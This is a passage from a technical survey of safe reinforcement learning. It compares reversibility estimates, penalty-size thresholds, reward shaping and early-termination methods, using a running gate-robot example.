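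Agents trained with these estimates for 10,000 episodes learned to push a box where they could still move it instead of into a corner, provided that the penalty compared reachability across all states. But the update assumes a deterministic environment. If the robot once got through the lock that usually jams, the program would then score the way out at γ_r, as if it always worked. Early in training, the program often underestimates reachability because it can't distinguish a state with no way back from one where the agent hasn't found the way back yet. The computation also grows with the number of pairs of states. A thousand states make a million pairs, and the house with 30 breakable objects has more than 10¹⁸. Krakovna and colleagues say that the exact measure is intractable beyond grid worlds and suggest using a set of representative states.

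If the agent only needs to be able to return to its starting states, it can learn how to do so directly. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu et al., 2017) trains a forward policy for the task and a reset policy whose reward is high in states similar to the starting ones, such as a running robot standing upright near its starting point. The two policies take turns and share their experience. Before the agent carries out an action proposed by the forward policy, it checks Q_reset(s, a), the estimated return of the reset policy after that action. If this is below a threshold Q_min, the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy fails to reach a starting state in a set number of attempts, the agent requests a manual reset.

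If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is the probability that the reset will succeed, so Q_min works like the threshold q. The experiments with simulated robots, however, used graded reset rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, so Q_reset could approach 100, and Q_min was usually 10. In those experiments, Q_reset combines how likely the robot is to return, how long it takes and how close it gets.

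The method reduced manual resets. In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut them by 78 per cent without slowing the agent. A robot arm learning to push a puck reached the same reward as under standard training with half as many resets. A running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many and reached a higher reward.

Q_reset measures the current reset policy, while R measures the best possible one. An untrained reset policy can therefore make safe states look unrecoverable and stop the agent from exploring. In the grid world, agents that used cautious rules to combine several value estimates failed to solve the task when Q_min was high. The opposite error, a high estimate for an unfamiliar dead end, is more dangerous. Eysenbach and colleagues reduce this risk by training many value networks. With only one network, their agent needed many resets and still failed to learn the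 pushing task. They also concede that an agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one.

With an accurate model, the agent can avoid that first visit. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train a backup policy that steers a robot to a small base set, where a simple controller provably keeps it. A program simulates the backup policy from the robot's current state for a fixed time, and accepts the state if the simulated path avoids the failure set and ends in the base set. The backup policy needs no separate proof, because the simulation checks what it would do. The base set also meets the condition on home, since the robot can stay there. Yun and colleagues report 100 per cent safety on two tasks, including one with a quadrotor that has a 10-dimensional state. Their guarantee requires known, deterministic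 dynamics, so it would not cover a gate that is modelled incorrectly.

The benchmark *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) measures how learning without manual resets breaks down as environments become less reversible.

### Clues in the order of events

A broken vase doesn't become whole again, so the order of events contains information about what can be undone. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, record an agent acting at random and use the recordings to train a network h that assigns each state a number. Training increases h over time as much as possible while penalizing large changes. One version maximizes the average of Δ − λΔ², where Δ = h(s′) − h(s) is the change in h between consecutive states s and s′, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

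If a share f of the moves between two neighboring states goes forward and the rest goes back, the best rise in h between them is (2f − 1)/(2λ), as long as no other route connects them. The robot crosses the gate only one way, so f = 1 and the rise is 1/(2λ). A robot that starts at the Dock and picks its actions at random moves to the Hall twice and returns once, on average, before it crosses the gate. So f = 2/3 for the step from the Dock to the Hall, and h rises a third as much as it does at the gate, even though the robot can undo this step at any time.

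In a grid world with vases, h rose by about the same amount each time the agent broke a vase and stayed flat as the agent moved around, so it roughly tracked the number of broken vases. In the puzzle game Sokoban, h rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall. Rahaman and colleagues then trained an agent with a penalty for large rises in h. The agent broke fewer vases but also reached its goal less often, which they expected because they had not ensured that every goal was reachable without breaking something. Because the penalty ignores falls in h, the agent cannot cancel it by lowering h again, as it could under potential-based shaping.

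The method can fail in several ways, most of which Rahaman and colleagues describe. When they added a clock to what the agent observed, h partly tracked the clock. If the recorded agent were skilled at mending pottery, whole vases would come after broken ones and h would rank the two in the wrong order. In a simulation of a car without friction, where motion looks much the same forwards and backwards, h was nearly constant and therefore uninformative. Two states with no route between them can also have equal values, so a difference of zero does not show that the agent can get from one to the other. More fundamentally, h reflects what a random agent tends to do, while R depends on what the best policy could do. Closing a door that opens with a four-digit code would look almost irreversible, even if the agent could learn the code.

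Grinsztajn and others (2021) trained a classifier on the order of observations instead. According to Xie and colleagues, the classifier takes pairs of states from a limited window of the agent's history and learns to predict whether a move from one to the other is more likely than the reverse. The labels come from the history itself, so nobody has to add them by hand. The Hall comes before the Yard in every pair that contains both, while the Dock and the Hall appear in both orders.

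*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes the fixed window, which can miss longer routes back, and the use of one threshold for all states and actions, which needs retuning for each environment. It replaces the classifier with a running estimate of how often the agent returns within K steps, and adds a rollback operation that undoes bad moves. K makes the allowed delay explicit. But if the estimate counts only actual returns, a robot that works in the Hall all day would make the step from the Dock look irreversible.

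### Asking for help

Xie and colleagues train a classifier to estimate whether a state is reversible, using labels from a person, who can often tell at a glance that an object has fallen off the table. Their agent asks for a reset when the classifier's output falls below 0.5, and the person who resets it also labels the states it has visited. Labeling takes few checks because every state after an irreversible one is irreversible too. The person checks the middle of the run, then the middle of whichever half contains the first irreversible state, and so on, so a run of 25,000 steps needs about 15 checks.

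In a maze, 3,260 checks were enough to label 200,000 states. In two simulated manipulation tasks, the agent needed 80 and 124 resets, or roughly one per 25,000 steps. Agents needed significantly more resets with *Leave no Trace* or with the order classifier, to which Xie and colleagues had added their own rule for requesting resets. Those methods did not use human labels, so part of the advantage came from extra information.

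A classifier can help with the task and still be a poor measure of reachability. In the maze, it correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible but everywhere else as irreversible, including places the agent could leave. Xie and colleagues count this as an advantage because it keeps the agent from wandering. The same mislabeling would be a serious error for a designer who wanted to know which places the agent could come back from. They also warn that when irreversible states appear only late in training, the classifier may misjudge them and delay the request for help.

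Their setting assumes that the best policy for the task stays among recoverable states, which is false for the gate robot. The experiments used only simulated robots, so they give no direct evidence about language-model agents, which might send an email or delete the only copy of a file.

Xie and colleagues also prove how much classifier errors can cost. Their method replaces the reward in irreversible states with R_min − ε, slightly less than the lowest task reward R_min. If the classifier is off by at most e in every state, the learned policy falls short of the best return by at most

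2e(R_max − R_min + ε)/(1−γ)²

where R_max is the highest task reward. No two returns can differ by more than (R_max − R_min + ε)/(1−γ), so the bound is informative only when e is below (1−γ)/2. That allows an error of up to 5 per cent at γ = 0.9, but only 0.5 per cent at γ = 0.99.

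## How large a penalty must be to keep an agent out of unrecoverable states

Xie and colleagues' method uses a classifier to mark irreversible states, so the agent starts losing reward as soon as it enters one. The reward in those states can therefore be only slightly below the task's minimum. Often, though, the designer can recognize only the failure that comes later, such as a car ending up in a river. The penalty for that comes when it is too late to brake. To make the driver slow down in time, the discounted penalty must outweigh whatever the driver gains by speeding.

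A small change to the gate example produces the same delay. Suppose the robot can recharge at the Dock and in the Hall but not in the Yard, where its battery lasts for T steps. A flat battery counts as failure and ends the run. A robot that has just crossed the gate has plenty of charge and earns 1 per step, but it can no longer avoid failing.

The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy avoids the failure set forever. Here it consists of the Dock and the Hall. A robot inside the kernel can always stay inside, but once outside, it will fail whatever it does. A penalty for failure is therefore large enough if it makes leaving the kernel worse than staying from every state in it.

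The return requirement becomes a special case if the designer declares every state outside the recoverable set a failure state, but this requires computing that set first. Penalizing only the flat battery avoids the need to find the kernel's boundary, but the designer must then choose the size of the penalty.

### A finite penalty is enough

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove that a finite penalty is enough and give a formula for it. They use a one-off penalty p, which the agent pays when it enters the failure set. Let T_f be the longest time that any policy can put off failure from any state outside the kernel. An agent outside the kernel then collects at most the highest reward available there, r_U, until it fails, and discounting reduces the penalty by at most a factor of γ^T_f. So its value is at most

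r_U (1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1−γ) − pγ^T_f

The first term does not depend on p, so a larger p can push this bound as low as the designer likes. It has to be low enough that leaving the kernel is worse than staying. Let r_leave be the highest reward for any action that leads out of the kernel or is taken outside it, r_stay the lowest reward for any action that stays inside, and V_min the lowest value of any state inside under the best safe policy. The condition is

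r_leave + γ · (the bound above) < r_stay + γV_min

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = [ r_U (1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1−γ) + (r_leave − r_stay)/γ − V_min ] / γ^T_f

If the penalty is above p*, an agent that starts inside the kernel and follows any optimal policy stays there and earns as much task reward as it could under any safe policy. Massiani and colleagues call the resulting value function a safe value function.

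For the robot with a battery, γ = 0.9, r_U = r_leave = 1 and r_stay = 0. V_min is 7.2, the value of the Dock, which is one step from the Hall, which has a value of 8. We can also directly calculate the smallest penalty that works by comparing the return from crossing with the return of 8 from working in the Hall.

| Steps the battery lasts in the Yard | Smallest penalty that works | p* from the formula |
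|---|---|---|
| 10 | none needed | 2.2 |
| 20 | 8.3 | 23 |
| 50 | 421 | 750 |
| 100 | about 84,000 | about 147,000 |

With a 10-step battery, the robot stays in the Hall without any penalty because failure would end its rewards so soon. With a 100-step battery, deterring the robot takes a penalty of about 84,000, even though its reward never exceeds 1 per step. The formula overestimates the penalty needed because it compares the best state outside the kernel with the worst state inside, even if the agent never has to choose between them.

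The factor 1/γ^T_f is responsible for most of the growth. Because of it, the longer an agent can put off an inevitable failure, the larger the penalty must be, which is counterintuitive. Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, the designer should penalize the earlier one. For example, a designer who knows that crossing the gate dooms the robot should penalize the crossing rather than the flat battery.

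*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) instead offsets discounting with a penalty that grows over time. The penalty for entering the unsafe region at step t is 1/(γ^t(1−γ)), so its value discounted to the start of the run is 1/(1−γ) whenever the failure happens. The state must then include t, because the penalty depends on it.

#### How task rewards change the threshold

Massiani and colleagues tested how the task reward affects the required penalty, using a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. The satellite had to settle at a height of 10, and the discount factor γ was 0.6. When the reward was 1 for being at rest at that height and 0 otherwise, any penalty above zero was enough, because a satellite that was bound to fail could not collect the reward.

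They then tried two rewards of the kind designers use to speed up learning. The first gave 1 for being near the right height at any speed, so a satellite passing that height too fast to avoid a crash also received it. This raised the penalty needed for a safe value function to 111. The second subtracted reward for moving fast and for using the thruster, which lowered the reward in some safe states and raised the necessary penalty to 136. Both penalties are about a hundred times the size of the ordinary rewards. The gate, like the first reward, gives the agent a reason to leave the kernel, because the tasks with the highest rewards on the map lie outside it.

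### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that actions are deterministic, that the agent never leaves the failure set after entering it, and that T_f is finite. The second assumption is easy to relax. If the agent can keep collecting reward after failing, the penalty must offset that reward too, and discounting keeps the total finite. Suppose the designer treats the original Yard, where work never runs out, as a failure state and applies the penalty p once on arrival. At γ = 0.9, crossing returns 10 − 0.9p, so any penalty above 2.2 keeps the robot in the Hall.

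T_f is always finite in a deterministic environment with finitely many states, but not necessarily in a continuous one. The closer a pencil on its point starts to perfect balance, the longer it takes to fall, with no upper limit, so p* is infinite. Massiani and colleagues point out that smooth models of machines often have this property even when the real machines fail in bounded time.

When the outcomes of actions are uncertain, Massiani and colleagues expect the theorem to still hold if the kernel is replaced by the set of states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the disturbance. If that set is empty, they expect penalties to harm performance, since no policy can avoid the penalty altogether.

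#### Why a very large penalty can still be a mistake

An optimal agent never incurs a penalty above p*, so raising it further does not change the value of any state inside the kernel. But the agent must first learn an optimal policy, and Massiani and colleagues warn that very large penalties can discourage exploration and make the numerical problem badly conditioned. They also note that the proof breaks down when a neural network represents the value function. A network uses the same parameters for states on both sides of the kernel's edge, so a huge negative value on one side can distort the estimates on the other.

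Yun and colleagues recently trained agents with a low and a high penalty, using ten random seeds per setting and 1,000 test episodes per seed. In a driving task, the vehicle had to follow a winding path that sometimes left the permitted lane.

| Task and method | Safe episodes | Typical tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| Driving, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 m |
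| Driving, Yun and colleagues' method | 100% | 0.53 m |
| Quadrotor, low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Quadrotor, high penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Quadrotor, Yun and colleagues' method | 100% | 0.59 m |

The high penalty made the agents safe, or very nearly so, but their driving error of 1.11 metres was larger than safety required. Yun and colleagues' method was just as safe with less than half the error. The high-penalty agents had therefore not found the best safe policy, which an optimal agent would find under a sufficient penalty. Yun and colleagues' method also had a known model and a backup controller, so the comparison doesn't show that a better-chosen penalty would have reduced the error as much.

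The penalized agents used soft actor-critic, a popular algorithm with an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, show that the theorem changes under such a bonus. The optimal policy picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the action's value and the temperature α sets the weight of the bonus. If crossing the gate is worth 5 less than working and α = 1, the robot is still 1/148 as likely to cross as to work. A larger penalty shrinks this chance but never removes it, so no finite penalty reproduces the strict constraint exactly.

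The designer can avoid this problem by having the trained agent always take its most likely action. Above a finite penalty, those actions match the most likely actions under the strict constraint. In a grid world with a cliff, a stronger entropy bonus (a higher temperature) also kept agents further from the edge, where fewer actions are safe, although they took longer to reach the target. The experiments suggest, but do not prove, that a higher temperature makes the most likely actions safer when noise disturbs them.

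### A penalty on every step after failure

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, charge a per-step penalty instead. In their modified environment, an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and receives −C on every step. They assume that an unsafe action leads to an unsafe state within H steps. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max, so an unsafe action can return at most r_max for H steps followed by −C forever:

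[ r_max (1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H ]/(1−γ)

A safe action can always return at least r_min/(1−γ). Requiring the first quantity to be below the second gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, this condition becomes C > 0.106. This is much smaller than the penalties above, but it applies at every step after failure, forever, so its discounted total at the moment of failure is 10.6. For the same rewards, with T_f = 10 and V_min = 0, Massiani and colleagues' formula gives a one-off penalty of 12.7.

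Part of the remaining difference arises because Thomas and colleagues define H from the first doomed state, while their proof counts from the action that leads there, one step earlier. Replacing H with H + 1 corrects this and raises the threshold to 0.117 per step, or 11.7 in total. The last unit of the difference comes from a reward that the other formula allows for in the failure state.

The bound is convenient because it depends only on the range of rewards and an estimate of H, not on the value of any state. Thomas and colleagues argue that H is short in many physical tasks, since a driver, for example, never has to look further ahead than the time the car takes to stop. Their algorithm learns several models of the environment, uses them to simulate 10 steps ahead from states the agent has visited, and recomputes C from the rewards seen so far. They tested it on four simulated robots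 that had to move forward without falling over or, for one robot, without its head touching the ground. The algorithm earned rewards comparable to those of several model-free methods, with far fewer safety violations.

The safety theorem does not quite cover the algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested. The theorem requires the agent to assume the worst outcome that its models allow. In practice this made the agent too cautious to explore, so they averaged over the models instead. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) adapts the same bound to agents that learn only from recorded data, using it to cap the estimated value of unsafe actions and of actions that the recordings don't cover.

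### A penalty the agent estimates for itself

Both formulas assume that the agent can avoid failure completely. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, drop this assumption and call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as small as possible. Their tasks have no discounting, and every run ends in either a goal or an unsafe state. They replace the reward for entering an unsafe state with what they call the Minmax penalty:

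min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) · D/κ }

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards. The diameter D is the longest average time to finish, across all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. D matters because an agent may prefer a quick failure to a long, low-reward trip to the goal. The controllability κ measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. Each pair of policies has a state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and κ is the smallest of these differences over all pairs. The definition must exclude pairs that are equally safe, since two safe routes around the same hazard would otherwise make κ zero.

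Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any reward below this value makes every optimal policy safe, whatever the task's rewards are. Their smallest example is a chain of four states where every step gives a reward of −1. From the start, one action is meant to lead to a halfway point on the way to the goal, and the other to an unsafe state. Each goes the wrong way with probability p. At the halfway point, the agent stays where it is with probability p on each step.

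When p = 0, the agent loses 2 in reward on the way to the goal, so it chooses to fail unless the penalty for failing is larger than 2. The diameter D is 2 and κ is 1, so the Minmax penalty is exactly 2. When p = 0.25, κ falls to 0.5 and the Minmax penalty rises to 4, although comparing the two actions directly shows that any penalty above 2.33 is enough. A penalty based on the diameter alone would still be 2, which is too small. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also found that this penalty did worst in this example.

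The same calculation conflicts with the second half of the theorem, which states that any penalty milder than the Minmax penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe. Here the Minmax penalty is 4, but the optimal policy is also safe under a penalty of 3. As p approaches one half, the Minmax penalty grows without limit, while a penalty of 3 remains enough. The Minmax penalty is therefore better treated as a sufficient penalty than as the smallest one.

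#### Experiments with the estimated penalty

Computing D and κ would require knowing how every policy behaves, so the practical algorithm sets the penalty to the difference between the highest and lowest state values the agent has estimated so far. This penalty ignores κ. Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue that the estimate will correct itself, because accidental failures lower the value estimates and so increase the penalty.

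The first test used Lava Gridworld, where an agent gets 1 for reaching a goal, loses 0.1 per step and has to avoid a patch of lava next to its starting point. A random action replaced the chosen one on 25 per cent of steps. The test compared fixed penalties between 0 and 5 with the estimated one, over 10,000 episodes and 70 runs. Small penalties led to policies that often ended in the lava, while large ones slowed learning. The estimated penalty gave a good balance between safety and learning speed. It grew as the chance of a random action rose from 0 to 50 per cent, although the agent inevitably fell into the lava more often.

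In Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, a robot had to reach a series of goals without touching any hazards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues made the task harder by ending the episode at the first collision, with a reward of −1. They compared TRPO, a standard algorithm, with a version of TRPO that used the estimated penalty and with two methods that limit a separate cost. They averaged the results over 10 runs of each method. The estimated penalty greatly reduced the failure rate. The other methods, including those with a cost limit of zero, kept colliding but earned higher returns, partly because the reward favored moving straight towards the goal. In a simpler task with one large pillar and 5 runs per setting, random actions had little effect on the failure rate.

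The method applies only to unsafe states that end the run, and it treats them all as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues note that breaking a vase and hitting a baby would get the same penalty. In a later version for an August 2026 conference, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) present the difference between the lowest and highest estimated values as the method itself. They stress that it works with any learning algorithm and adds no settings to tune.

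### When some risk is acceptable

Penalties are poorly suited to cases where a designer will accept a small risk in exchange for more reward, as Massiani and colleagues show with a two-action example. "Stay" earns nothing and is safe, while "leave" earns a reward and leads to failure. With γ = 0.1, an agent that leaves with probability θ has a discounted risk of 0.1θ and a return of 0.1θ before any penalty. If the designer allows a risk of 0.01, the best policy is to leave with probability 0.1.

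With a penalty p for failure, the return becomes

0.1θ(1 − 0.1p)

If p is below 10, the agent does best by always leaving, and its risk is ten times the limit. If p is above 10, the agent does best by never leaving, which keeps it within the limit but earns no reward. At 10, the return is zero for every θ, so the policy the designer wants is optimal, but so is every other θ, and the return gives a learning algorithm no basis for choosing among them. So no penalty guarantees that an optimal policy will both stay within the limit and earn as much as the limit allows.

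The best policy under a risk limit may have to randomize, while an agent that maximizes a single reward randomizes only between actions of equal value. This is also why a reward could not express Moldovan and Abbeel's δ-safety. The problem does not arise when the permitted risk is zero, because the constraint then forbids the actions that leave the kernel, and the best policy among the remaining actions need not randomize.

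A slippery floor would create this problem at the gate. Suppose each step of work in the Hall carries a 1 per cent chance that the robot slides into the Yard, where the run ends with a penalty p. At γ = 0.9, the robot works in the Hall if p is below about 89 and otherwise retreats to the Dock and never works again. A designer could not adjust p to make the robot work about half as much, for half the discounted risk.

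One response, from Jiang, Mai and colleagues, is to add the agent's accumulated cost to its state and penalize only the trajectories that break the constraint. The agent can then behave differently when little of its cost allowance is left, which a penalty that depends only on its location does not permit.

Some designers also require a policy that doesn't randomize, since it is easier to explain. In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) found that a simple learner may then never settle on a policy. In their example, moving left is quicker but riskier than moving right, and the probability of failure must not exceed 0.85. Always moving left fails with probability 0.89, but moving left once and then always right fails with probability 0.82. An agent whose current policy is to move right therefore calculates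 that moving left is within the limit and switches. Under the new policy, the risk of moving left exceeds the limit, so the agent switches back, and the cycle repeats forever.

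## Reward shaping and early termination

An agent that receives a penalty only when it fails learns nothing from the penalty until then. Designers often help by adding reward shaping, which means small rewards for progress and small penalties for setbacks. A designer could base the shaping on reachability, penalizing the robot whenever the Dock becomes harder to reach and rewarding it whenever the Dock becomes easier to reach. But the standard form of shaping does not change which policies are optimal, so it cannot keep the robot out of the Yard.

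### Shaping that cancels out

Careless shaping can change what the agent learns to do. When Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper of that name by Ng, Harada and Russell.

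Ng, Harada and Russell avoid this by using a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why by adding up the extra rewards along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

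Each potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the task never ends, γ < 1, and Φ is bounded, these terms cancel and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's policy doesn't affect its starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount. Shaping therefore preserves the best policy and also the full ranking of policies, which Skalse and Abate want a reward to get right.

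For the gate, let Φ be the reachability of the Dock, with γ = γ_r = 0.9. Then Φ is 1 at the Dock, 0.9 in the Hall and 0 in the Yard.

| Plan, starting in the Hall | Shaping on the first step | Shaping on each later step | Discounted total | Return with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross, then work in the Yard | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 9.1 |
| Work in the Hall forever | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.9 | 7.1 |

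Shaping subtracts a total of 0.9 from the robot's return, all at once if it crosses and over time if it stays. Crossing is therefore still better by 2, as it was without shaping. A larger potential doesn't help, because multiplying Φ by 1,000 raises the amount subtracted to 900 in both cases.

Shaping can still speed up learning. Klassen points out that a potential equal to the optimal value function V* would make every state's optimal value zero in the shaped task, so the agent would only have to look one step ahead. Reachability is the optimal value function for the task of getting home, so it is a good potential for training a return policy. In the Hall, the shaping term is 0 for going back to the Dock, −0.09 for working and −0.9 for crossing. The robot can tell from a single step which way home is, but the task reward must still make going there worthwhile.

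According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that no other kind of added reward preserves the optimal policies under every possible transition function. A designer who wants an added term to impose a constraint therefore has to use one of these other kinds, but even then the term may be too small to change the agent's choice on a particular map.

#### When the episode ends

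The cancellation is incomplete if the task stops after N steps. Grześ shows that the shaping then adds γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and the agent can influence the first term through its choice of final state. In his example, one final state has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has no reward but a potential of 1,000. With shaping, an agent one step away from both prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99. He fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a trajectory ends.

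Without that correction, shaping can keep the gate robot in the Hall, but only because it works as a bonus for finishing within reach of the Dock. With γ = 0.9 and a 10-step episode, multiplying Φ by anything above 4.2 is enough. With a 100-step episode, the multiplier has to exceed about 84,000, because discounting shrinks the bonus more over a longer episode.

### Charging only for losses

Suppose the designer instead charges the robot for each fall in Φ, never pays it for a rise, and leaves out the factor γ:

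penalty = β · max(Φ(s) − Φ(s′), 0)

The robot now receives no penalty while it works in the Hall, because Φ stays at 0.9. Crossing brings a penalty of 0.9β, which no later step cancels. This penalty is again applied only once, so the robot stays if β is above 2.2, the same threshold as for a penalty on entering the Yard.

At the gate, the difference comes from leaving out γ. If the designer kept γ and removed only the positive shaping rewards, the robot would still receive a penalty of 0.09 per step for staying and 0.9 for crossing, since neither plan included a positive shaping reward. Removing those rewards matters for moves the robot can undo. Each trip from the Dock to the Hall lowers Φ by 0.1, so a robot that commutes between them receives a penalty of 0.1β for every outward trip, even though it can always return to the Dock.

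This suggests testing any added term by comparing its discounted totals along the plans the agent might choose. If the totals are equal, the term cannot affect the choice. If they differ, the term reverses the choice only when it favors the plan with less task reward by more than the gap in task reward.

The penalty that Rahaman and colleagues built from their arrow-of-time potential h passes this test. The penalty is β · max(h(s′) − h(s), 0), with no offsetting reward when h falls and no factor of γ. But h also rises when the robot leaves the Dock, by a third as much as at the gate. If β is set so that the penalty for crossing is 3, the robot stays in the Hall but receives a penalty of 1 each time it leaves the Dock. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that one can pass the rise through another increasing function, such as a step function. With the step set between the two rises, the robot would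 be penalized for crossing the gate but not for leaving the Dock.

Xie and colleagues' reduced reward for irreversible states also passes, because it lowers the reward on every step in the Yard and on none in the Hall. A penalty that compares the robot's state with a stepwise baseline (the state it would be in if it had done nothing on that step) passes too, provided that the penalty counts only losses.

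### Ending the episode

A designer can also end the episode when the agent violates a constraint, so that it forfeits all later reward. The loss then depends on how much more the agent could have earned, and the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty size. If crossing the gate ends the run, the robot gets 1 for crossing and gives up the 8 it could have earned in the Hall.

This works only if carrying on is worth more than stopping. Suppose the designer subtracts 2 from every reward to make the robot hurry:

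| Rewards | Work in the Hall forever | Cross, which ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| as before | 8 | 1 |
| all reduced by 2 | −12 | −1 |

Termination deters the robot from crossing the constraint boundary when rewards are positive, but encourages it to cross when they are negative, because crossing is the quickest way to stop losing reward. In a task that never ends, subtracting a constant from every reward lowers all returns equally, so the robot's decisions don't change. If the robot can end the task, subtracting a constant encourages it to end the task sooner, while adding one encourages it to continue longer.

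This is a known source of error in imitation learning, where a program infers rewards from demonstrations. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) attributes it to the final state's implicit reward of zero, which is better than any negative reward and worse than any positive one. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes two tiny environments to detect it. In both, the agent can move back and forth until time runs out or leave early, but every reward is +1 in one and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards stopping does well when the rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1.

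*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) handles the problem by giving the agent a reward r_e after termination. The paper proves that if r_e is low enough, the optimal policy is the same as in the original constrained problem. In the second row of the table, a reward below −1.22 on every step after the crossing would make the robot stay in the Hall. The method then amounts to a per-step penalty like the one Thomas and colleagues use.

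Ending an episode at the first violation can reduce the experience an agent needs, since it never has to learn how to behave afterward. Sun and colleagues derive a bound on worst-case regret, the reward an agent loses while it learns. If half of a thousand states are off limits and the agent could never leave them, stopping at the first violation roughly halves the bound. But an agent whose episodes keep ending early sees little of its environment. In their maze with lava, a random agent mostly visited the area around its starting point. Sun and colleagues address this with a network that summarizes the agent's recent experience and helps it generalize to places it has seldom visited.

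Termination also comes too late if the run ends only when the robot's battery goes flat in the Yard. With γ = 0.9 and no further penalty, ending the run then keeps the robot in the Hall only if the battery lasts at most 14 steps.

### Ending the episode a little

Strict termination also causes problems for legged robots. Early in training, a robot breaks some limit on almost every step, so it never collects enough reward to learn what to do. *CaT*, short for Constraints as Terminations (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024), replaces the all-or-nothing rule with a probability δ that a violation ends all reward from that step on. In practice, the program multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ instead of randomly ending the episode and resetting the robot. This has the same average effect and amounts to lowering the discount factor after a violation.

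The method divides each constraint violation by a running estimate of the largest recent one, caps the result at 1 and multiplies it by a maximum probability p_max for that constraint. The largest of these products is δ. For hard constraints, such as a knee hitting the ground, p_max is 1. For soft ones, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot can explore before it learns to comply.

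In the gate example, the δ needed to keep the robot in the Hall depends heavily on when a violation counts. If only the crossing counts, the return from crossing is 10(1 − δ), so δ has to exceed 0.2. If every step that begins in the Yard counts, the reductions compound and a δ of 0.028 is enough. Doubling all rewards leaves both thresholds unchanged, whereas a fixed penalty would also have to double.

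Chane-Sane and colleagues trained a four-legged robot called Solo-12 with more than 60 constraint terms. In simulation on flat ground, averaged over four training runs, they found:

| Method | Total reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full termination at any violation | 0 | – |
| Same method, all constraints hard | 0 | – |
| N-P3O, which adds constraint terms to the learning objective | 593 | 8% |
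| Constraints as Terminations | 683 | 0.5% |

Neither strict version learned anything. On a real obstacle course, the robot trained with proportional termination succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 per cent of the time. It managed the stairs sideways in only 42.5 per cent of attempts, and often did not attempt them. When the researchers turned the task itself into a constraint, so that failing to follow the commanded speed also reduced future reward, success on those stairs rose to 85 per cent, but violations on the whole course rose to 1.7 per cent. An agent that can lose its future reward by trying something difficult may learn to stand still, much as a robot under a strict return requirement may never leave the Dock.

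These results concern limits that the robot can break on one step and satisfy on the next. One advantage of the method is that a robot outside the limits still earns some reward for moving back towards them. This advantage does not apply to irreversible losses, because a robot in the Yard has nothing to move back to.

Engineers have since applied the method in spacecraft and lunar robotics. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) favors taking the largest violation instead of the sum, because one can then add constraints without retuning the others. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) notes that, as a result, simultaneous violations are penalized no more than the worst of them. This is probably harmless for joint limits, but it could repeat a familiar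 problem with side effects, since a robot already receiving the full penalty for breaking one vase would receive no extra penalty for breaking another on the same step.

#### What the reduced discount optimizes

In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) work out which constrained problem such methods solve. They call 1 − δ the continuation probability. An agent survives if no violation has triggered a termination by some random time, where the discount factor determines how much less likely later times are. The constraint requires the probability of survival to stay above a chosen level.

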